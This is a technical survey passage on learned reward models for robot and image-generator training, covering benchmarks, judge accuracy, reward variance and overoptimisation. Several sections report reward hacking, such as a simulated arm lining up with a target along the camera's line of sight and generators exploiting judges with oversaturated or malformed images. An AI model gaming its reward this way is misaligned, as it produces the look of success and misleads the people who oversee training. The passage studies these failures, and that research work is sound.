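Public robot recordings mostly show successes, which leaves few failures for training a judge. Lee and colleagues obtained failures in three ways for RoboReward, published in January 2026. Every example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), based on the end of the attempt.

The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". As with CrossPairs, the judge can't distinguish the examples by how the video looks. GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans the alternative instructions, a small language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second method cuts a successful video short. The third adds natural failures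 from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and score the attempts.

Lee and colleagues trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 examples. For their benchmark, one person checked each example and rejected any with an unjustified score, which left 2,831 after sampling. They then compared 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the label.

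| Judge | Rank | Error, all groups | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall figure probably overstates how well GPT-5 mini performs, because the model helped to write and check the labels, and the people who verified the examples saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini. RoboArena supplies over a third of the examples but counts as only one of 23 equally weighted groups in the overall figure.

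The same split affects the evidence for training on artificial failures. When RoboReward 4B was trained without them, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed almost the same (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Artificial failures clearly teach the judge to recognise failures of the same kind on many different robots, but the benchmark provides no evidence that they help with natural ones.

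### Does an accurate judge train a better robot?

Lee and colleagues first studied this question in simulation, on three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to judge attempts by predicting success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress score from 1 to 5. Policies trained on either progress score learned nearly as fast as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on success-or-failure predictions did much worse. They also trained policies with judges from different stages of the judges' own training, and found that a judge's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated strongly with the policy's success ($r = 0.83$).

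They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the judges had not seen. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training with the more accurate judge produced the better policy on both tasks, although two judges are too few to establish a general rule. In a simulated test by Wu and colleagues, RoboReward 8B lowered the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 53.4%. They used it to produce a score every 10 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained it to judge finished attempts.

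Liang and colleagues found a similar division in RoboReward 4B, which was among the best judges at identifying complete attempts but kept its score the same through about three quarters of the moments when the robot made or lost progress. This insensitivity can't fully explain the poor result in simulation, because Wu and colleagues' own progress model had the same weakness. Still, a judge's accuracy on finished attempts is weak evidence that it can guide a robot step by step.

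### Why false positives matter most at the start

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, rated some failures too high and some successes too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When asked to describe the first video, it wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box, apparently giving what usually happens next rather than what the video showed.

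Accepting a failure is a false positive, and false positives do the most damage while successes are rare. Suppose the robot succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and $b$ of failures. The share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and a robot succeeds 5% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so only about 32% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the robot already succeeded half the time, that share would be 90%. For the weaker robot, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share to 83%.

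As with image generators, purely random errors would only slow the training. The robot's average reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = b + (a-b)\,p$$

which increases with $p$ as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures. But a judge's errors follow patterns. If it accepts 95% of attempts in which the monkey hovers over the towel, and 90% of those in which the monkey lands on it, hovering pays better and the policy will learn to hover.

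Missing a success usually does less harm than rewarding a failure. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that randomly adding false positives damaged learning far more than adding false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for rewards from vision-language models. In a language-model experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the errors only delayed its learning. But if a judge rejects every success on some kind of task, the policy has nothing to learn from.

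This suggests making the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 attempts labelled by hand, this threshold produced far fewer false positives than accepting any "yes".

### Rewriting the judge's instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026) presents Demo2Reward, which makes the judge stricter by changing its instruction without changing its weights. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the task, in which a person has marked when the task is complete.

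A program first cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments. Most of the clips stop before the task is done, so the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, should answer 0 to those and 1 to the rest. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it raises

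$$O = \text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. With this weighting, rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips is worth as much as going from accepting no finished clips to accepting them all. An instruction that led the judge to reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers from one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the 100-step search ten times and keep the best result.

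| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With the original instruction for the nut-and-peg task, the judge accepted clips of the unfinished task more often than clips of the finished task. In a separate run on this task, the policy's reward rose throughout training, but the policy never succeeded.

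The new instructions list visible conditions, such as a mug being fully under the coffee machine with a green dot showing near the spout. Some instructions don't match the scene. One describes a blue stick as red, and another, for closing a box, also requires the box to be lifted off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that odd descriptions may match how the judge perceives the scene. Policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates.

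The rates in the table come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so the judge may make more errors on new attempts. Every demonstration also ends in success, so the search can't make the judge better at rejecting failed attempts, such as placing the wrong object. Even so, the new instructions raised success on simulated tasks by up to 40 percentage points. With the new instruction, a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well as with a hand-written success check, and about 20 points better than with the original instruction.

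### When the camera can't see depth

A stricter instruction doesn't help if the picture itself is ambiguous. A camera maps a point at sideways position $X$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. A target 1 metre away and 0.2 metres to the side appears at $0.2f$, and so does a gripper 0.5 metres away and 0.1 metres to the side. In the image they overlap, although they are half a metre apart.

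In a 2025 course project, three Stanford students tested whether a policy would exploit this. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, a vision-language model from Google, scored camera images of the scene. Before any training, the students measured the correlation between the score and the gripper's closeness to the target. It was 0.6 when the gripper and target differed in position only parallel to the image, and −0.2 when they differed only in depth.

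The policy learned to earn rewards by lining up the gripper with the target from the camera's viewpoint, often without reaching it. After training, more than 80% of its attempts ended with the gripper in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight to the target, and only 7% reached the target. The students then trained another policy using a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. Lining up with one camera no longer reliably earned a reward, and success rose to 41%.

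This was a small study of one simulated task, with few runs because each took about 35 hours. The same problem occurs with real robots, though. Liang and colleagues rated over a third of their single-camera videos as not fully showing whether the robot had done the task, and none of the judges they tested could report that a video was inconclusive. Five judges that accept several synchronised views were more accurate when given them.

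The students doubted that their remedy would work in many other settings, and extra views can't correct a judge that misreads the instruction. In a simulated task from *CriticHack* (2026), the robot has to open the middle drawer but can pull out the upper one, which is already partly open, even when both are in full view. According to Liang and colleagues, training against a fixed visual reward in such tasks can make the robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

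## Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

In the RoboReward experiments, the more accurate judge trained the better robot. Researchers usually compare image reward models by accuracy too, because measuring it takes far less computing than fine-tuning a generator. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred:

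$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_k, y_{w,k}) > r(x_k, y_{l,k})\big]$$

Only the order of the two scores counts, so a gap of 0.001 is worth as much as a gap of 5.

### Two benchmarks and their labels

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing text mixed with images, and reasoning about images.

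For the first three tasks, nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders. If at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed, Hu and colleagues dropped the pair as too easy. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made which output. Hu and colleagues also removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner, which left about half of the 5,900 rated pairs. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were kept.

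The first filter removes any pair on which the nine models agree, whether or not they are right, before a person has seen it. The benchmark therefore excludes mistakes that all nine models share, although a policy trained with any of those models could exploit them.

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces EditReward-Compass, a benchmark of 2,251 pairs of edited images that imitates the comparisons made during reinforcement learning. During GRPO, a judge compares outputs that one model made from one instruction, and these tend to look alike. The researchers therefore sampled from six editing models with added noise, much as Flow-GRPO does. For tasks that need reasoning or world knowledge, they used ten models. Three experts proposed pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which all five checkers agreed.

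Two outputs from the same model are harder to compare than two from different models. On the text-to-image task of MMRB2, where same-model pairs make up 57.4% of the whole benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of different-model pairs but 70.4% of same-model pairs. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 71.0% and 59.1%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how well it would do during training, when the outputs it compares all come from one policy.

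### The standings

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest MMRB2 scores for a specialised reward model. They trained one judge for image generation and another for editing, each with 9 billion parameters. Each judge writes criteria for the prompt, weights them, scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. The table combines their results, published in August 2026, with the October results for the Thinking Reward Model.

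| Judge | Type | MMRB2, text-to-image (%) | MMRB2, editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General, open weights | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| RubricRM, 9B | Reward model | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| Thinking Reward Model, 9B | Reward model | 67.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| EditReward, 7B | Reward model | – | 67.2 |
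| HPSv3, 7B | Reward model | 60.2 | – |

Hu and colleagues report the same two figures for Gemini 3 Pro, so the name in the first row may be wrong. With 1,000 pairs, a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the top three scores in each column are too close to rank.

On EditReward-Compass, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 74.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 72.7% and the open model Qwen3.6-27B with 71.8%. The best preference-trained model in that comparison, EditReward, scored 56.0%. The later Thinking Reward Model scored 64.0% on whether an edit follows the instruction, compared with Gemini's 83.2%, but it beat Gemini by 66.0% to 60.0% on whether the rest of the image stays the same. The benchmark isn't fully independent of this model, because the two papers share a first author and some of the model's training instructions come from Edit-Compass, which also supplied the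 benchmark's instructions.

The rankings depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.4% on MMRB2's editing pairs when Kan and colleagues tested it, but 51.4% in *Think Before You Score*. A different instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on EditReward-Compass by about 13 points. The method used to extract a model's judgment also matters. In Hu and colleagues' tests on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% when it compared two images in words, and 58.3% when they used its probability of "Yes" for each image. UnifiedReward, a version of the same model trained on preferences, scored 59.8%. Changing the extraction method therefore produced most of the gain that preference training appears to produce.

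The choice of benchmark can even reverse the ranking of two models. On GenAI-Bench, PickScore from 2023 scored 70.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.2%, but on MMRB2, PickScore scored 57.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 67.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly on MMRB2 because they were trained on images from older generators.

Some apparent errors also come from the labels. Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench, then kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and RubricRM's from 74.1% to 84.5%. The discarded pairs had wrong labels, mismatched images or no clear winner.

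### What accuracy leaves out

Hu and colleagues tested whether judges with higher MMRB2 scores pick better outputs. They had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs, using two generators for each of the four tasks. The judges' MMRB2 scores correlated strongly with the quality of the outputs they picked ($r > 0.8$ for every task and generator). When GPT-5 picked the outputs, the generator FLUX's score on a test of prompt following rose from 73% to 79%.

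Unlike picking from eight outputs, reinforcement learning changes the generator and can move it towards images that don't resemble any in the benchmark. In earlier experiments, equally accurate reward models produced generators of different quality. Adding CrossPairs didn't change a reward model's accuracy on human preferences, but the generator trained with the resulting reward model did far better on GenEval. RationalRewards and its teacher were equally accurate on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, but the generator trained with RationalRewards was considerably better.

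Average accuracy can also hide a consistent bias. On MMRB2's reasoning task, GPT-5 was right 70.2% of the time. When only one answer included an image, it was right 88.2% of the time if people preferred the answer with the image, and 38.9% if they preferred the text-only answer. An assistant trained with GPT-5 as the judge could raise its reward by adding images, whether or not they helped.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another property that accuracy misses. The reward variance for a prompt $x$ measures how far apart the reward model places the outputs that the policy is likely to produce:

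$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a language model usually gives one of three answers. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both may rank the answers perfectly, but the second has 1,600 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

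$$t \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the policy, the size of the increase and the KL penalty. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because accuracy counts all pairs equally. For example, a reward model might correctly rank one excellent answer first out of 1,000 but reverse the order of the other 999. It would be right on only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, an accuracy of 0.2%. Training with it can still work well, since the policy only has to learn to give that one answer.

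The same reward model can give widely different rewards to one policy's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their proofs don't cover image generators or GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which keeps updates large even when reward variance is low.

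### From 1 to 26 billion parameters

RewardDance provides the most direct evidence on whether a larger reward model trains a better image generator. Wu and colleagues built reward models from five sizes of the vision-language model InternVL and used each one to fine-tune two generators. People then rated how well the generated images matched 240 prompts.

Each reward model's accuracy was measured on familiar and unfamiliar pairs. The familiar pairs are 2,500 examples held out from the reward model's own training data. The unfamiliar pairs are more than 4,000 examples from public datasets. The last column shows the results when Seedream 3.0 received no further training and the reward model only guided a search for better images.

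| Reward model | Familiar pairs (%) | Unfamiliar pairs (%) | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.70 | 69.10 | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2B | 69.36 | 69.59 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4B | 65.37 | 71.92 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8B | 74.92 | 71.94 | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26B | 78.44 | 80.90 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

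Larger reward models generally trained better generators, but how much size mattered depended on the generator. The smallest reward model produced more than half of FLUX.1-dev's total gain (3.7 of 6.6 points) but little of Seedream 3.0's (0.8 of 10.7). Increasing the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters added 3.2 points for the full version of Seedream and 1.8 for a version about a fifth of its size. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger reward models. This fits the result that the best reward model depends on the policy, although two sizes of one generator are weak evidence for a general rule.

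The video results are similar. People compared clips from a fine-tuned version of the video generator Seedance 1.0 with clips from the original, and rated the fine-tuned version's clip as better, the same or worse. The score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons. Between the smallest and largest reward models, it rose from 28% to 49% for text-to-video and from 29% to 47% for image-to-video.

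Accuracy on familiar pairs doesn't rise steadily with model size, since the 4B model does worse than the 2B one. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better predicts the final result. This holds for Seedream 3.0, where accuracy on unfamiliar pairs ranks all five results correctly and has a correlation of 0.89 with them, compared with 0.82 for accuracy on familiar pairs.

For FLUX.1-dev, the pattern reverses. Accuracy on familiar pairs ranks the results correctly, with a correlation of 0.88, while accuracy on unfamiliar pairs has a correlation of only 0.75 and misplaces the 2B and 4B models. These correlations are calculated from the table, and with five points each, the differences between them don't mean much. Size alone also ranks the Seedream results perfectly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from other benefits of a larger model. Testing a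 reward model on unfamiliar data is still sensible, because the generator will produce new kinds of image as it trains.

### Size against format

Wu and colleagues attribute the benefits of scaling to the generative format. But in their direct comparison, at 8 billion parameters and with no reference image, taking the reward from the probability of "yes" instead of a regression layer added less than a point.

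| Change to the reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to generative, at 8B | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| 8B to 26B, generative | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| 1B to 26B, generative | +2.9 | +9.9 |

For Seedream 3.0, the full increase in size raised the score over 30 times as much as the change of format did. For FLUX.1-dev, the change of format raised the score slightly more than the step from 8 to 26 billion parameters did, but both gains are so small that they could be due to chance. If each of the 240 prompts were scored only as right or wrong, a score of 81 would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Giving partial credit and using the same prompts for every generator reduce the uncertainty, but not enough to make a gain of 0.3 convincing without repeated training runs.

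Showing that reward models need the generative format to benefit from scaling would require evidence that regression models stop improving as they get larger. Wu and colleagues report human ratings for a regression model at only one size, so a regression model with 26 billion parameters might have done just as well.

### What high reward variance can show

Wu and colleagues also say that RewardDance resolves reward hacking. They argue that once a generator learns to exploit the reward, it produces near-identical images that all score high, so the rewards vary less. Late in training, the spread of rewards nearly disappeared with the 1B and 2B reward models but stayed wide with the 26B model, which they describe as "proving their resistance to hacking".

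High variance shows that the outputs still get different scores. It doesn't show that the high scores are deserved. Split the reward into a part $Q$ that reflects real quality and a part $H$ that the generator gains by exploiting the judge. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(H) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,H)$$

Suppose the judge gives dark images higher scores, and the generator makes images of equal quality but varying darkness. Then $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is zero and all the variance comes from $H$. The variance could stay high while training made the images steadily darker. A fall in variance could also be a good sign, if it happened because nearly all the images had become excellent.

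The way Wu and colleagues measured variance adds to the difficulty. They computed it over windows of 1,000 training iterations, which include many prompts. For rewards pooled in this way,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big)$$

The first term is the spread among images for the same prompt, and the second is the spread between easy and hard prompts. If the generator collapsed to one image per prompt, the first term would be zero, but the second could still be large. The variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so a larger judge that gives more extreme probabilities would produce a higher variance even if the images were the same.

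According to Razin and colleagues, variance determines how fast training can proceed, and accuracy determines whether it raises the true reward. On that view, the wide spread under the 26B model suggests that the generator could keep learning, but is little evidence of what it was learning.

The human ratings are better evidence because the raters judged the images themselves, not the reward. If the generator had gained its reward mainly by exploiting flaws in the reward model, its match to the prompts would not have risen by 10.7 points. Scores on GenEval, which don't come from the reward model, also rose from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream 3.0 and from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev. But the ratings cover only whether an image shows what the prompt asked for, so they wouldn't reveal an unnatural style or a loss of variety. Wu and colleagues also collected ratings only for the finished generators,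 so we can't tell whether human ratings and rewards diverged during training.

### A better judge and an equal editor

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the image editor SenseNova-U1.5 under identical settings with two judges, their own 9-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model and the 72-billion-parameter EditScore. Variance, accuracy and results all differed between the two.

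| | Thinking Reward Model, 9B | EditScore, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore's own benchmark, overall quality (%) | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| MMRB2, editing (%) | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| EditReward's benchmark, two images (%) | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| EditReward-Compass, instruction (%) | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| EditReward-Compass, consistency (%) | 66.0 | 62.6 |
| Fall in reward spread within groups by step 300 | 14.9% | 50.5% |
| Trained editor, ImgEdit (4.30 before) | 4.52 | 4.51 |
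| Trained editor, GEdit-Bench, English (8.20 before) | 8.33 | 8.31 |
| Trained editor, GEdit-Bench, Chinese (8.19 before) | 8.34 | 8.37 |

The smaller judge scored higher on every reward benchmark, and its scores stayed much more spread out, yet the two editors performed almost equally well at the end of training. Bai and colleagues measured the spread within groups, which avoids mixing prompts. They argue that the wider spread gives training a more useful signal, but the results show no benefit by the end of the run. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrower spread does harm only once noise or ties begin to determine how outputs are ranked.

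A judge also doesn't need high benchmark accuracy to be useful. The Thinking Reward Model is right on only 58.2% of MMRB2's editing pairs, well behind the general-purpose models. Even so, it improved all five editors that Bai and colleagues trained with it, including BAGEL, whose ImgEdit score rose from 3.37 to 3.91. MMRB2 leaves out easy pairs by design, but an editor in training still produces obvious failures, and a judge that recognises these can improve it a lot.

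The near tie may be partly due to how the tests are graded. Vision-language models grade both ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench, and *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* reports that such benchmarks often disagree with human judgement, particularly for strong editors. SenseNova-U1.5 was already strong before this training, so the scores could miss differences between the two trained editors that people would notice. Bai and colleagues did not report human ratings of either editor.

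## How do policies exploit a learned reward?

A judge that ranks existing images well can still work poorly as a training reward. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, and an output can score high either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. As training continues, overrated outputs can come to dominate.

### Why optimisation finds a judge's errors

Suppose a judge's score $\hat X$ for an image is the image's true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$. The two are independent, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among images with the score $\hat x$, the average quality is

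$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x$$

If quality and error vary equally, images that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and the other point comes from the judge's errors. Selecting images with high scores therefore also selects for large errors, even when the errors are random.

In this simple model, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality can fall if the judge's errors grow as the policy moves away from the outputs the judge learned from. For example, longer answers may usually be better in a reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. A policy trained on those scores writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps.

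*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this exploitation in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

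The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The gold score followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-$n$ selection:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. The researchers chose the second formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

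Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives the peak:

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. It falls back to its starting value when $d$ reaches 7.4, and further training pushes it below that. The proxy score rises throughout, so a researcher who watches only that score can't tell when to stop.

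Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training against a proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

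All these reward models were regression models for text. The gold standard was also a model from the same family as the proxies, so the experiment does not include the mistakes human judges make. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the first formula to their results, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. This is narrower than reward hacking, which also includes cases where the true reward stays flat.

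Image generators can follow a similar pattern even when the reward model is trained on millions of human votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a regression reward model that researchers at Arena trained on about 5 million votes from its leaderboard. When they used it as the only reward for the generator FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best of five checkpoints won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%, even with an added reward for accurate text.

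### Three rewards and one image generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared how different rewards go wrong. They trained Janus-Pro, a unified model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards:

- HPS, an encoder that learned from human choices and tends to favour attractive images.
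- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt are present.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Its score comes from the probability of its answer, so it is the only generative reward model of the three.

Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds, unnaturally strong colours, and objects that matched the prompt less well. The scores in this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and lower scores for visual appeal. A plain scene probably makes the objects easier to recognise. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the detector, the scores improved more steadily, but the colours were still too strong.

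Malformed objects appeared in all four cases. The generator drew distorted tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably checks that an object is well formed, and a detector can recognise a tennis racket even if its frame is bent.

### A reward for well-formed objects

To test whether reward models detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. Ties count as half right in the table's accuracy figures.

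| Reward | Type | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Encoder | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | Encoder | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Generative | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward | Generative | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | Generative | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

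Three other measures of image quality scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

UnifiedReward's main weakness was that it often gave both images the same score, because its ratings are whole numbers. When the scores differed, it favoured the clean image in 86 of 110 pairs (78%), close to ArtifactReward's 161 of 200 (80.5%). ORM uses a probability as its score, which should be more fine-grained, but seven of the eight ORM scores in the examples that Hong and colleagues print are exactly 0 or 1.

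In one of those examples, for a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the clean image 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score. If these two images made up a GRPO group, HPS would give the flawed image an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1, and the generator would learn nothing from the other two rewards.

ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.75 and the flawed one 0.27. It is the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights unchanged, and it answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

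$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers optimised only the instruction. A program starts with a one-sentence question and finds images that the model gets wrong. A language model then works out why and rewrites the question, and the program keeps the versions that make the correct labels most probable. The final instruction is to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The search needed only about 200 labelled images. It is unclear whether the 202 test pairs are separate from those images, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high. Gumbsch and colleagues later used a similar search for robot tasks.

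Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and retrained Janus-Pro. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the resulting images on the WISE benchmark, from 0 to 1. Each arrow goes from the rating with the original reward alone to the rating with ArtifactReward added.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
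| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

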